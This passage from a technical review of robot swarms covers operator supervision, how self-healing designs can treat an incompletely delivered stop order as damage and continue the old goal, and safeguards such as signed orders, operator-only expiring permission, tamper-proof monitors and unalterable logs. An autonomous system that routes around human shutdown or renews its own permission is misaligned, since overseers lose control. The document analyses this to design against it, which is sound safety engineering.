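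Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots in small steps. Designers can add replacements this way, but they can't control when robots fail. The effects in the study were modest, and spotting a missing drone is only a small part of supervision. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often flag the loss. Operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The loss would also be harder to see in a self-healing formation than it was in the study, because the other drones would close the gap.

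The alarm rate gives another estimate of how many robots one person can supervise. In the earlier example, each robot fails once every eight hours and the detector wrongly flags 1% of working robots each minute, so each robot causes about 0.7 alarms an hour. An operator who spends two minutes on each alarm can keep up with about 40 robots, with no time for anything else. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the number to about 160. On these assumptions, the quality of the diagnosis matters more than the operator's skill at watching.

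Displays that summarise the swarm, such as heatmaps, can reduce workload, but Hunt and colleagues report that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults. Field teams have also divided the work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Over five large field experiments, its members settled into five roles:

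- The swarm commander set the objectives and the plan but did not command the robots directly.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics in the control software.
- A swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff filled the remaining roles.

A claim that one person can control a large swarm should therefore specify who else is looking after the robots.

### Changing the goal

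Operators can change what a swarm does without steering each robot. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), also from the OFFSET programme, describes a system in which the user draws a target distribution on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should concentrate, and the system sends it to every rover. The user then watches the rovers directly, on a map and on plots, and draws a new distribution if the result is wrong. The amount of drawing does not grow with the number of robots.

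*Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* (2024) notes that human operators also oversaw the decentralised systems that teams deployed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in difficult underground environments.

The weak point is a change of goal that reaches only part of the swarm. Suppose an operator moves the search from one tunnel to another and a third of the robots miss the message. Those robots will keep searching the old tunnel, and if they meet the others, each group may see the other as behaving abnormally. A detector that treats the majority as normal would then flag the smaller group, even if that group had received the new order. Numbering the orders would help, because a robot could recognise the newer one and adopt it instead of comparing behaviour.

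Besides checking an order's number, robots need to check that it came from an authorised person, for instance by verifying a digital signature. Otherwise a Byzantine robot could invent an order with a higher number.

### When a shutdown looks like damage

Self-healing protects a swarm from the loss of some of its robots, and an incomplete shutdown causes that same loss. The conflict would develop as follows:

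1. People order the whole swarm to stop, but only some robots receive the order.
2. Those robots obey, so they fall silent or stand still.
3. Their neighbours notice the missing messages or the unexpected behaviour and class them as failed.
4. The remaining robots take over the vacant roles, including the leader's if necessary.
5. The group continues towards the goal it had before the order.

A stop order shuts down the robots that people can still control, while those out of contact keep running.

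Several published designs contain the steps that this argument needs. The clearest example is the simulated drone formation in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026). Every drone stores the picture that the swarm should form. It claims one position in the picture and keeps renewing the claim, which its neighbours pass on. If nobody renews a claim, its strength halves after each fixed period, called the half-life. After one half-life, any fresh claim by a working drone overrides it, and after about seven it no longer counts.

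The drones never learn that another has been destroyed, but they respond to its silence. At Horaira's illustrative rate of ten time steps a second, with a half-life of 20 steps, the others could take a silent drone's position after two seconds, and its old claim would expire everywhere within 14 seconds. When half the drones vanished at once, the survivors restored the picture in 96–100% of runs at normal difficulty. Drones without a position wait as spares and fill later gaps.

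Each drone in this design has access only to the picture, its own state and what its neighbours send. If an operator landed one and it stopped transmitting, the others would have the same evidence as if it had crashed. An orderly departure would not keep the position empty either, because a drone that gives up its position voluntarily marks it as free, which lets the others take it sooner.

A swarm designed for space also returns to its original goal after recovery. *Decentralized Bi-Level Optimization for Cooperative Orbital Transportation of a Rigid Payload* (2026) describes spacecraft that push a shared load, each sending a regular heartbeat signal. A missed heartbeat or a departure from the planned path triggers a recovery, in which the craft bring the load to rest, drop unresponsive or misbehaving members, and plan a new route to the original destination. A craft that obeyed an order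 to stop pushing could set off both triggers, and the group would then halt only temporarily before carrying on.

Unplugging the operator's ground station might not stop a swarm either. In *Swarm Relays*, the station is a member of the swarm with the role of "root". When no operator is present and several robots could take that role, they agree among themselves which one will, so an autonomous swarm can stay organised without the station.

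Experiments have come close to testing the conflict between self-repair and stopping a swarm, but none here has tested it directly. The Brussels researchers who built the "nervous system" for swarms shut down real robots by remote control, including the leader, and the others reorganised. In *Bubble-raft inspired shape-assembly in flying robot swarm for uniform formation*, 60 simulated robots formed a sphere, the researchers removed half, and the remaining 30 filled it again. They also removed real drones one by one from a formation of 18. These researchers removed robots to imitate failures and counted recovery as success. How the same swarms would respond to an order meant for all of them can only be inferred from their designs.

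A stop order obeyed by every robot would leave none to make repairs, which is the main objection to the argument, but it is hard to get every robot in a large swarm to obey. If each of 60 robots has a 90% chance of receiving an order, the chance that all of them receive it is about 0.2%, and on average six miss it and carry on. Sending the order three times would raise the chance of reaching all 60 to about 94% if the attempts were independent, but a robot behind a rock wall would miss all three.

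Designers could reduce the conflict by giving robots a message that distinguishes a deliberate stop from a failure. The message would also have to specify whether the stop applies to one robot or the whole swarm, because people who withdraw a worn robot usually want the others to fill its place, while people who end the mission want them all to stop. The merging robots built by Mathews and colleagues already have a suitable channel, since the leader's heartbeat specifies what the others should do if they detect a fault. It could also carry an instruction to stop if the heartbeat ends, although the group would then be unable to replace its leader.

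Software that restarts failed programs also needs to distinguish a crash from a deliberate shutdown. The fleet software that replaces crashed processes would restart a process that people had shut down on purpose unless they also told it not to.

### Places where stopping is dangerous

Even a stop command that reaches every robot can cause harm, because halting on the spot is not always safest. In simulation, robots that O'Keeffe shut down blocked corridors that working robots needed. In a real tunnel, stopped robots could also block a rescue team.

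A drone with several rotors falls if its motors stop, and it can hover only until its battery runs down, so stopping it should normally mean a controlled landing on clear ground. If a whole swarm lands at once, the software that prevents collisions has to keep running during the descent, even after the rest of the mission has ended. In orbit, a spinning load keeps spinning when its thrusters switch off, so the craft have to use the thrusters to bring it to rest, as the recovery procedure for the shared load does.

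The longer a halted robot stays near a radiation source, the more likely radiation is to damage its electronics or corrupt its data. The robot may then be unable to restart, leaving an obstacle that people cannot safely remove. A better order would send the robot out of the high-radiation area before stopping it, but this means letting a robot that people no longer trust keep driving.

Stopping a swarm mid-repair carries the same risk as a repair that fails halfway, so the software would need to finish the current step or return to a stable arrangement before switching off.

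Designers must also decide whether a stop command turns off the robot's radio. A robot that stops its wheels but keeps signalling can hold its neighbours in place, as the e-pucks with failed motors did. Turning off the radio avoids this, but people then cannot restart the robot remotely or request its position. A stopped robot could instead send a separate signal meaning "stopped by order". Its neighbours would use this signal to avoid the robot but ignore it when calculating the centre of the swarm.

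A stop command therefore needs to be defined for each type of robot and place. It should also have a time limit, so that a robot that cannot reach its preferred stopping place does not keep searching indefinitely.

### A separate radio for operators

If operators send orders over the robots' own network, those orders depend on the system that may be misbehaving. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor flights with eight drones that each carried two radios. One connected the drones to one another. The team added the other, which had a long range and low bandwidth, for safety and used it only to communicate with ground control.

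The shared network sent messages first-come, first-served. Broadcasting the drones' collision-avoidance data took about 300–500 milliseconds, and an order on the same network would have competed with it. A stop order is short, so it needs little bandwidth, and it can reach each drone directly without being relayed by other drones.

The second radio adds weight, cost and power use, which matter in a swarm meant to use cheap robots. It helps little where rock or water blocks radio signals. It also protects against fewer faults if both radios connect to the same computer, since a software hang could stop that computer from acting on the order. The drones flown by Phillips and colleagues had one computer for basic flight control and another for collision avoidance. In a design like this, the operator's radio would be most useful connected to the flight controller, so that an order to land would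 work even if the other computer had frozen.

### A stop signal passed between neighbours

Robots can relay a stop order to others that the operator cannot reach, each repeating the order before it stops. If the farthest robot is ten links away, each attempt takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, and half of all messages are lost, each link needs two attempts on average. The order then takes about six to ten seconds to arrive, and a drone flying at 2.5 metres a second would travel 15 to 25 metres in that time.

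Stopped robots have to keep repeating the stop order for as long as their batteries allow, because a group that was out of contact may return an hour later, or someone may launch a replacement. In Horaira's design, new drones start without any stored claims. If new robots also started without the stop order, they would begin work among the stopped robots unless those robots were still repeating it.

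A stop order should stay in force until a newer, authorised order cancels it. Horaira's swarm is good at repair because it follows the opposite rule for claims, which expire when nobody renews them so that other drones can replace dead ones. If designers used one messaging system for both, with the same expiry rule, stop orders would also expire unless renewed.

One false stop message could halt the whole swarm, and a Byzantine robot could block a genuine one. Signatures let robots detect forged orders. Having several routes through the network limits the harm from blocked messages, but in a narrow tunnel a single hostile robot may be the only link to the robots beyond it.

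### Permission that expires

Both kinds of signal work only if the message arrives. Designers can instead make robots stop unless they keep receiving permission to continue, as a train brakes when the driver lets go of a safety handle. A robot that loses contact will then stop.

Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey, who worked on NASA's ANTS concept, took a version of this idea from apoptosis, the programmed death of cells. Many cells in the body die unless they keep receiving signals to survive. Under the ANTS plan, craft that can no longer move would self-destruct or leave the swarm. Vassev and colleagues, who include both men, cite Sterritt and Hinchey's paper *Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* for this plan.

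In that plan, damage triggers the removal, but human control would require a craft's lack of permission to trigger it. The direction of communication would also have to change, because the regular health messages in ANTS go from workers to their rulers, and permission would have to go from people to every craft.

#### Choosing how long permission lasts

Suppose 20 robots inspect a mine during an eight-hour shift, moving at 0.2 metres a second. Each loses contact with the operator 16 times in a shift, for five minutes on average, and regains it when other robots come back into range. The operator renews each robot's permission every ten seconds while there is contact. If gap lengths are exponentially distributed, the chance that a gap outlasts a permission of *L* minutes is e<sup>−*L*/5</sup>.

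| Permission lasts | Farthest a robot can drive after the last renewal | Unwanted stops per robot per shift | Unwanted stops in the swarm per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 m | 13 | about 260 |
| 5 minutes | 60 m | 6 | about 120 |
| 15 minutes | 180 m | 0.8 | 16 |
| 30 minutes | 360 m | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| 60 minutes | 720 m | 0.0001 | 0.002 |

In this example, 30 minutes might be a reasonable choice. It causes less than one unwanted stop per shift across the whole swarm, but a robot out of contact could keep going for half an hour after people decided to stop it. That delay might be acceptable for slow robots in an empty mine but not for drones over a town.

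Random message loss hardly matters, because even if half the renewals were lost, a robot in range would almost never miss all 90 that the operator sends in 15 minutes. Long gaps in contact matter much more, and the exponential assumption may understate them. If one gap in a hundred lasted an hour because a robot had entered a dead end, a 30-minute permission would cause about three more unwanted stops per shift. Operators would need records of real gaps before choosing a limit.

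#### Keeping the robots from renewing it themselves

Robots could shorten the gaps by passing permission to one another. But if each robot restarted the timer when it received a copy, two robots could keep each other running forever after the operator had stopped sending. Horaira's claims avoid the equivalent problem because only the owner of a claim can set its time, and the others copy it unchanged. Horaira proved that every copy of a dead drone's claims therefore expires, regardless of the network's layout or how many messages are lost. Permission could work the same way, with only the operator able to set the time of issue.

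For permissions to expire on time, the robots' clocks would have to roughly agree. The outdoor drones synchronised theirs to a common time standard, but satellite time is unavailable underground. Small errors hardly matter when permission lasts half an hour. A robot whose clock resets during a software restart is a bigger risk, since an expired permission might look valid again. A robot that does not know the time should wait for a new permission.

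The swarm also must not be able to appoint a new source of permission. A robot may safely inherit the leader's job of assigning positions, but if it also inherited the authority to renew permission, the limit would disappear as soon as the leader failed. The same applies to a robot that takes over as root when the operator's station is absent.

#### What happens when it runs out

A robot that stops because it is out of contact may stay out of contact, especially if its neighbours have stopped too. It would be better for the robot to drive back to the last place where it had a signal and stop there, with fixed limits on how far and how long it can travel. An attacker can halt the swarm by jamming the radio for longer than the permission lasts, so a swarm doing urgent work, such as finding survivors, would need longer-lasting permission than one taking measurements.

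Permissions for different activities could expire at different times. In the mine, a robot might lose permission to copy itself, dismantle others or replace a leader after five minutes without renewal, then head back after 15 minutes and stop after 30. Most gaps in renewal would then pause nothing, and about a third would pause only the riskiest functions. During a deliberate shutdown, the robots would stop repairing the group well before the last of them stopped moving. However, if a leader failed during a long gap, no robot could replace it, so the robots it had been coordinating would need a simple way to return on their own.

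## Checking a swarm before and during its work

Expiring permission limits how long a misbehaving swarm can keep running, but people would rather know beforehand that the swarm will behave. Engineers usually check this by testing a machine against its design, which is difficult with a swarm that repairs or copies itself, partly because the swarm may change after the test.

### Why testing each robot is not enough

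Checking one robot's program line by line doesn't show an engineer what a hundred such robots will do together. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini wrote that the desired behaviour is "not explicitly coded anywhere". They concluded that a design error at the level of the whole swarm can only be an error in its specification, the description of what the swarm should do. Someone therefore has to think of every unwanted behaviour in advance. Winfield and Nembrini noted that no formal method exists for this, so engineers do it by brainstorming.

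Even judging whether a swarm has succeeded can be hard. Robots that gather objects into a heap often cannot detect when they have finished. If nobody stops them, they may scatter the heap and build another one elsewhere.

Winfield and Nembrini argued that swarms should in principle be no harder to validate than other complex systems, as long as the tests are equally demanding. Their argument fits a swarm whose robots stay as they were designed. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics*, a 2025 research agenda, points out that a self-adaptive robot's physical form may vary during operation, so its software has to keep track of its body. After such a change, earlier test results describe the robot's old form. Self-replication also adds robots that nobody has tested.

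### Writing a swarm rule as logic

A simulation or a trial shows what happened in one run. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds in every run that a mathematical model allows. In 2005, Winfield, Sa and colleagues, in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied this idea to a rule called the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together by radio contact alone:

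- A robot drives forward while at least α other robots are in radio range.
- If fewer than α are in range, it turns round, because it is probably leaving the swarm.
- When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction, so that the swarm does not collapse into a tight cluster.

They wrote the rule in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for time. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "at some later moment". If con<sub>*i*</sub> stands for "robot *i* has enough neighbours in range", the property they wanted is

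$$\Box\,\Diamond\,\mathrm{con}_i \quad \text{for every robot } i$$

Robot *i* may lose contact with the swarm, but it must always regain contact later.

The method has four steps: the designer specifies each robot, combines these specifications into one for the swarm, specifies the emergent behaviour, and tries to prove that this behaviour follows from the swarm's specification. Each robot's specification needs a safety part, which lists the actions the robot may take, and a liveness part, which lists things that must eventually happen. The liveness part is needed because a robot that never moves would satisfy the safety part.

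Winfield and colleagues used a heavily simplified model in which robots moved one at a time on a grid, faced one of four directions and did not avoid obstacles. Early trials indicated that an automatic theorem prover could handle a version with a fixed number of robots and a finite grid, though slowly.

The choice of property matters as much as the proof. Winfield and colleagues also wrote a stricter version, in which every robot eventually has at least *k* neighbours and never drops below that number again. A swarm that has split into separate groups of *k* + 1 robots would still satisfy it.

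### A lost robot that never returns

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied model checking to the alpha algorithm. In model checking, software explores every state a finite model can reach to test whether a property holds. If the property fails, the software returns a sequence of steps that violates it.

Their smallest model used a five-by-five grid whose edges wrapped round, so a robot leaving at the top reappeared at the bottom. Each robot could detect others in the eight squares around it, and α was one. The property held for two robots moving in step, but with three the software found the failure below. Robots A and B drive north in one column, and robot C starts beside A in the next column, facing south. The table leaves out the wrapping and numbers the grid's rows from south to north.

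| Step | Row of A | Row of B | Row of C | Rows between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

C loses contact after one step and turns round, as the rule requires. But A and B still have each other as neighbours, so they keep driving. C follows at the same speed, two rows behind, and never catches up.

Dixon and colleagues tried to fix the problem by doubling the radio range, but a group of three robots could still lose one. When they raised α to two, all three could drive in the same direction forever, each waiting to regain a neighbour. They reproduced these failures in a separate simulation. Earlier work on the algorithm had already identified the flaw, and the remedy was the improved rule that Winfield and Nembrini used in their failure analysis.

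The two-robot proof depended on the robots moving in step. When they took turns instead, the property failed, because one robot sometimes had to wait before reacting to a loss of contact. Dixon and colleagues judged that moving in step was the realistic assumption, since real robots of this kind travel at almost the same speed and check their contacts several times per step. A robot with a worn motor does not travel at the same speed, so the proof would not cover a swarm that included one.

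### Why the number of states explodes

In this model, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of four directions and be in either of two modes, which makes 200 states. Each additional robot multiplies the number of combinations by 200.

| Robots | Combinations of states |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | about 10<sup>23</sup> |

On the team's desktop computer, the two-robot check took less than a second and the three-robot check took up to an hour. Faster computers help only a little when checking time grows this quickly. If each robot could also have one of the six faults in the marXbot study, or none, it would have 1,400 states, and three robots would have 2.7 billion combinations instead of eight million.

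Researchers therefore look for ways to leave out detail. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) applied symmetry to the same algorithm by recording positions relative to a reference instead of to the grid. Moving the whole swarm three squares east makes no relevant difference, so the software doesn't need to examine both cases. On a grid of 25 squares, this could divide the number of cases by up to 25, but adding one more robot multiplies it by 200.

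A model of a swarm has far fewer combinations to check if it counts the robots in each mode instead of tracking every robot. If each of 100 foraging robots is resting, searching or carrying, tracking every robot gives about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> combinations, while counting gives only 5,151. Dixon and colleagues describe a model of foraging robots that uses such counts to calculate probabilities. Because the counts leave out where the robots are, the model could not be used to detect a robot with dead motors holding its neighbours in place.

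### Proofs for a swarm of any size

A swarm that loses, replaces or copies robots has no fixed size, so a proof for exactly three robots is of limited use. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) built one model that represents swarms of every size. To check whether each robot keeps regaining contact, they track one robot in detail and record only which states are occupied by at least one of the others. If each of the others were driving forward, turning or returning, this record would have seven possible values, whether there were three of them or three million.

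If the property holds in the summary model, it holds in every larger swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the summary also allows sequences of events that no real swarm could follow, such as robots leaving a state endlessly without emptying it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore also looked for a cutoff, a number of robots large enough to settle the question for all sizes.

Their model lets robots drop out while the others carry on, so it suits swarms in which robots fail completely. But it assumes that all robots behave identically, which isn't true if one has partially failed or repaired itself with different parts.

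Model checking is still the usual approach. The survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) found 65 papers that modelled a robot system as states and transitions and expressed its required properties in temporal logic, and 58 of them used model checking. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) applies model checking to robots that run ROS 2, a common software framework. Swarm work often stops at the specification. *Towards a Formal Specification for Self-organized Shape Formation in Swarm Robotics* (2025) defines the states and events of a robot and of the shape it helps to form, as a basis for building the system. This corresponds to the early steps of the 2005 method but not the proof.

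### Building a safety argument with AERoS

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, backed by several kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a model. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) described how to build one for a swarm. They noted that existing robot standards cover individual machines but not hazards that arise from the group. They adapted a method for assuring machine-learning components and illustrated it with a swarm that stores and fetches coats in a public cloakroom at events for 50 to 10,000 people.

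The process has six stages, and each adds its own part to the safety argument:

1. Scoping. Engineers describe the surroundings, the robots and the swarm's intended output, and identify hazards such as a blocked exit path. They trace how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours to become a hazard for the whole swarm.
2. Safety requirements. They turn the hazards into measurable limits on performance, adaptability, surroundings and human safety. Most types have separate limits for normal work, work with faults and the worst acceptable case.
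3. Data. They decide what conditions the tests must include, what each robot may know, and how to measure success. In the cloakroom, a robot may store at most 2 gigabytes and exchange data only within 5 metres. The tests must cover every type of fault evenly.
4. Designing the behaviour. They write or evolve a rule for the individual robots, test whether the swarm performs well, and log the reasons for their choices.
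5. Verification. They check the rule against each safety requirement, using the method that suits it. Simulation or physical trials suit motor faults, because a faulty wheel is hard to model formally. A probabilistic model suits questions such as how long robots stand still.
6. Deployment. They list the ways in which reality may differ from the tests, and then test the real swarm in realistic conditions where they can shut all of it down in an emergency.

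The team's sample requirements show what such limits look like:

| Condition | Limit |
|---|---|
| A day without faults | Fewer than one collision at more than 0.5 m/s |
| A day with faults | Fewer than two such collisions |
| Half the robots have lost drive to half their wheels | Less than 10% more stationary robots |
| A tenth of the robots cannot communicate | Less than 10% more encounters with people |
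| An untrained visitor within 3 m | Speed below 0.25 m/s |
| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |

An expert in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team tried all but one of them in a simulation of their 4-by-4-metre laboratory arena. Some limits are too small to test on real robots. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in serious collisions when a tenth of the swarm cannot communicate. If a healthy swarm had one such collision every two days, this limit would allow less than one extra collision in 2,000 days.

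AERoS covers faults in detail but not repair. Engineers can return to an earlier stage when a test reveals a problem, but no stage covers a robot that changes itself in service. Abeywickrama and colleagues left the adaptation of individual robots to later work, though they acknowledged that autonomous systems need continued assurance after the design stage. Engineers could build on the existing stages to provide it. The system description in stage 1 includes the number of robots and their sensors, and the later stages depend on it. If a repair changes a sensor or replication adds a robot, that description changes, so engineers would need to review all evidence that relied on it.

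*Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, a 2024 follow-up, takes its requirements from AERoS. It criticises earlier formal models of swarms for not using data from simulations. Using such data would tie a model more closely to the system it describes.

### Ten questions before launch

*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) offers a quicker check, with ten questions for engineers to answer before a swarm leaves the laboratory. Four cover ethics, law, accountability and the users' ability to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and hacking, with one question on each for single robots and one for the whole swarm.

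They tried the questions on an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating "bubblebots" that would light up to show pollution in a harbour. An operator on shore would stop them with a message that spreads through the swarm, and they would then gather in one area for collection. A robot with a broken sensor or motor, or without power, would switch itself off. Other robots could detect a neighbour's failure and signal it. Short-term recordings of what each robot sensed, sent and did would help investigators reconstruct an accident.

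The paired questions are useful because robots that are safe individually can be unsafe as a swarm. One bubblebot is too small to damage a boat, but Hunt and Hauert recognised that 100 in the same place might, so they proposed safeguards to keep the robots from crowding together. However, their stopping procedure brings every robot to one area, so it would need to be reconciled with those safeguards.

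They did not discuss repair or changes after deployment. Their rule that a failed robot switches off avoids part of the problem, but it assumes that the robot can detect its own failure, which it cannot do if its program has frozen. For pollutants that threaten safety, they wanted formal verification or thorough testing, and suggested an approval process like the one for medicines in the United States. That approval would cover only the tested version, so a self-repairing swarm would also need rules for which changes require new approval.

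### Checking for collisions in flight

Tests cannot cover every change, so robots can also check themselves as they work. Phillips and colleagues did this with the eight outdoor drones that carried a second radio for the operators. Each drone repeatedly calculated its reachable set, which is all the states it could be in within a given time, in this case the next four seconds. The calculation was designed to leave out no possible state.

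#### Computing the set

The calculation starts with a box around the drone's measured position and velocity, large enough to allow for errors in satellite positioning. The software then pushes the sides of the box outwards to cover everywhere the drone could get to, given its current path and a simple model of its motion:

$$x(t+h) = x(t) + \dot{x}(t)\,h$$

Here *x* is position, the dotted *x* is velocity and *h* is a time step. A single step of four seconds is quick to compute but gives a box larger than necessary. The software therefore keeps halving the step and repeating the calculation, which shrinks the box, until it runs out of time. Phillips and colleagues allowed five milliseconds. In one example, a short calculation made two drones appear to be on a collision course, but a longer one showed that they were not.

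An oversized box can cause a needless stop, but it does not lead to a missed collision. Because the box covers the whole four seconds at once, two drones that would cross the same spot at different times can also trigger an alarm.

#### Comparing the sets

Each drone broadcasts its set twice a second with the time at which it will expire. A drone that receives a set checks that it is still valid and then tests whether it overlaps with its own. Two drones *i* and *j* are safe from each other, for as long as the sets remain valid, if

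$$\mathcal{R}_i \cap \mathcal{R}_j = \varnothing$$

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other at 5 metres a second, and each knows its position to within 1.5 metres. Ignoring errors in speed, the set of positions each drone could occupy over the next 4 seconds extends 21.5 metres ahead. The two sets first overlap when the drones are 43 metres apart, 4.3 seconds before they would meet. Each drone that detects the overlap brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

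This check avoids state explosion because no drone needs a model of the whole swarm. The calculation and comparison take a few milliseconds and radio communication takes 300 to 500 milliseconds, so a drone needs about half a second to verify that it will be safe for the next four seconds.

By the team's formula, the computer on each drone could handle nearly 4,000 drones. At the slower comparison speed the team measured in later flights, the limit would be nearer 630, but the radio network would fail with far fewer drones than that.

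#### What the flights showed

The team made 140 individual drone flights, including six swarm flights with all eight drones. The drones followed a target on the ground until the ground station ordered all of them to the same point at the same height, as a faulty controller might. The drones detected and avoided all 140 forced collisions, detecting them an average of 3.2 seconds ahead.

The 140 trials, all successful, are unusually strong evidence for this field. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to groups of robots, taken from five years of four conferences. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and 1% involved more than three drones outdoors. Still, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, and the trials are not fully independent because the same eight drones flew them at the same site.

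The flights also revealed problems that had not appeared in the simulator, which assumed perfect radio. Only about 60% of messages arrived. If losses are independent, the chance that at least one of five messages gets through is 1 − 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or 99%, so the team matched the broadcast rate to the prediction length to allow five attempts. The 99% figure would not hold if a hill or a failing radio blocked all five. In the second round of flights, the slowest messages took 1.9 to 2.8 seconds, up to 70% of the four-second prediction.

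In the first flights, the checker's calculation took about 15 milliseconds instead of five, because the software started another round of refinement whenever any time was left, even if there wasn't enough to finish it. The team added a formula that predicts how long the next round will take, which almost eliminated the overrun.

### What a collision monitor cannot tell

The collision check is valid only if a drone can brake, its position is right to within the allowed error, and its neighbours broadcast honestly. A drone with a dead radio sends no set, so the others have nothing to compare with their own. The experiments covered only collisions between drones, not collisions with buildings or people.

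More importantly for self-repair, the check does not test whether a diagnosis or repair was right. If a worn swarm mistook its two best drones for faulty ones and sent them home along clear paths, the sets would not overlap, so the check would raise no alarm. It would also raise no alarm if a drone installed a failing battery or took over the wrong role.

*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) distinguishes monitors that watch the system from monitors that watch its adaptations. The drones have a good example of the first kind. To build the second kind, engineers can extend a standard design for self-adapting software, in which a program monitors the system, analyses the data, plans a change and executes it.

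RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and execution, which checks a proposed adaptation against the safety requirements (*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*, 2026). *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) describes the project as still in an early phase of building the adaptation loop into its robots. One of its uses is a fleet of mobile robots with a global route planner, so it does not yet show how a swarm without central control would do the checking.

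### Checking the repairs themselves

#### A small monitor that repair cannot change

Each robot could have a small, separate program that can block unsafe repairs and that the repair software cannot alter. This program could enforce rules such as "never release a working part until its replacement is attached".

Such a program is small enough for model checking. If it has seven states (idle, alarm raised, alarm confirmed, repair approved, repairing, testing and back at work), ten robots have about 282 million combinations of states, compared with 10<sup>23</sup> for ten robots on the five-by-five grid. Checking several robots together is worthwhile because two may claim the same spare part. The overrun in the drones' collision checker shows that a small program still needs testing on the real hardware.

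Phillips and colleagues packaged the drones' software as a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so each drone flew the same version that had passed the simulated tests. Restarting from a protected copy of that container would restore the tested version after a crash, which suggests a way to keep the monitor intact.

Repairs complicate monitoring because a monitor's settings have to match the robot's body. If a drone replaces a motor with a weaker one, it needs more room to stop, but a monitor that nobody may alter would keep using the old stopping distance. If the repair software could change that distance, however, a faulty repair could also weaken the monitor. One compromise is to restrict the monitor to settings that engineers have approved, and to use the most cautious of them until the robot has passed a braking test.

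#### A fixed list of repairs

Engineers can also limit a swarm to repairs that they tried before deployment, such as restarting a program, swapping a named type of module or handing a role to a neighbour. Any other repair would need a person's approval. Laboratory trials can then provide evidence that no robot could gather during a mission. Showing with 95% confidence that a repair fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure. The Truss Link robot took a little over six minutes to replace its dead link, so 300 trials of that length would take about 31 hours.

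The list should also cover combinations of repairs, because two repairs that are safe separately may be unsafe together. A robot that could make any selection of ten approved repairs would have 1,024 possible configurations. Designers could cap the number of repairs between inspections, or require a robot to return to base after certain ones.

Ordinary tests may never trigger a repair, and then they provide no evidence about it. The RoboSAPIENS researchers are working on this problem for autonomous ships by automatically searching for routes that force the ship to adapt. Testers could do something similar for a swarm by deliberately injecting faults, including false ones, and checking both the repair and the decision to make it.

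#### Testing again after a repair

A repaired robot should be checked before it rejoins the others. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes ENTRUST, a method in which the analysis and planning behind each change also produce evidence that the change is correct. This evidence is added to an assurance case as the system runs, and may come from simulation, checks on the running system or model checking during operation.

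A robot also needs a physical test, because a new joint can be loose even when the plan is correct. The robot might drive a short course, brake, turn and exchange messages with a neighbour while the others treat it as an obstacle. A few minutes of testing can catch large mistakes but not rare ones, which is why the laboratory trials matter.

The swarm needs its own test because a robot that passes alone can still disturb the group. The limits in AERoS could be checked while the swarm works. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggested monitors that detect when a robot has stood still for too long. If the share of stationary robots rose past its limit soon after a repair, the swarm could undo the repair or withdraw the repaired robot. The robots would have to estimate that share from their neighbours' reports, or report to a base that can count them all.

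A swarm that copied itself would have to keep testing new robots. If each new robot needed a five-minute test with one tested robot present, and the swarm doubled every ten minutes, all the robots there at the start of each cycle would spend half of it on testing.

#### Records that a robot cannot rewrite

Some mistakes will pass every check, so people need to be able to work out afterwards what happened. Phillips and colleagues learned almost everything they did about timing and lost messages from their drones' logs. Each drone recorded the sets it sent and received, and the team collected the logs after landing. The logs showed, for example, that two of eight identical drones had much longer worst-case delays in the first round of flights, though the team did not establish why.

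A useful record of a repair would include the alarm, the readings that triggered it, the diagnosis, the robots that agreed with it, the part installed and the result of the test. Without the readings, an investigator could see that the swarm shut a robot down but not whether the shutdown was justified.

Storing the reachable sets takes little memory. If each set took 100 bytes, a drone in a group of eight that kept its own and its neighbours' sets would write about 6 megabytes an hour. At that rate, the cloakroom robots' 2 gigabytes would last for more than 300 hours.

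Keeping the log safe is harder, because the robot that most needs investigating may be lost down a shaft or may have changed its own log. The token-based swarms of Zakir and colleagues solve both problems by giving every robot a full copy. Simpler robots could send their neighbours a short fingerprint of the log (a cryptographic hash) every minute. The fingerprints would reveal later changes but could not restore a log that was lost with its robot.

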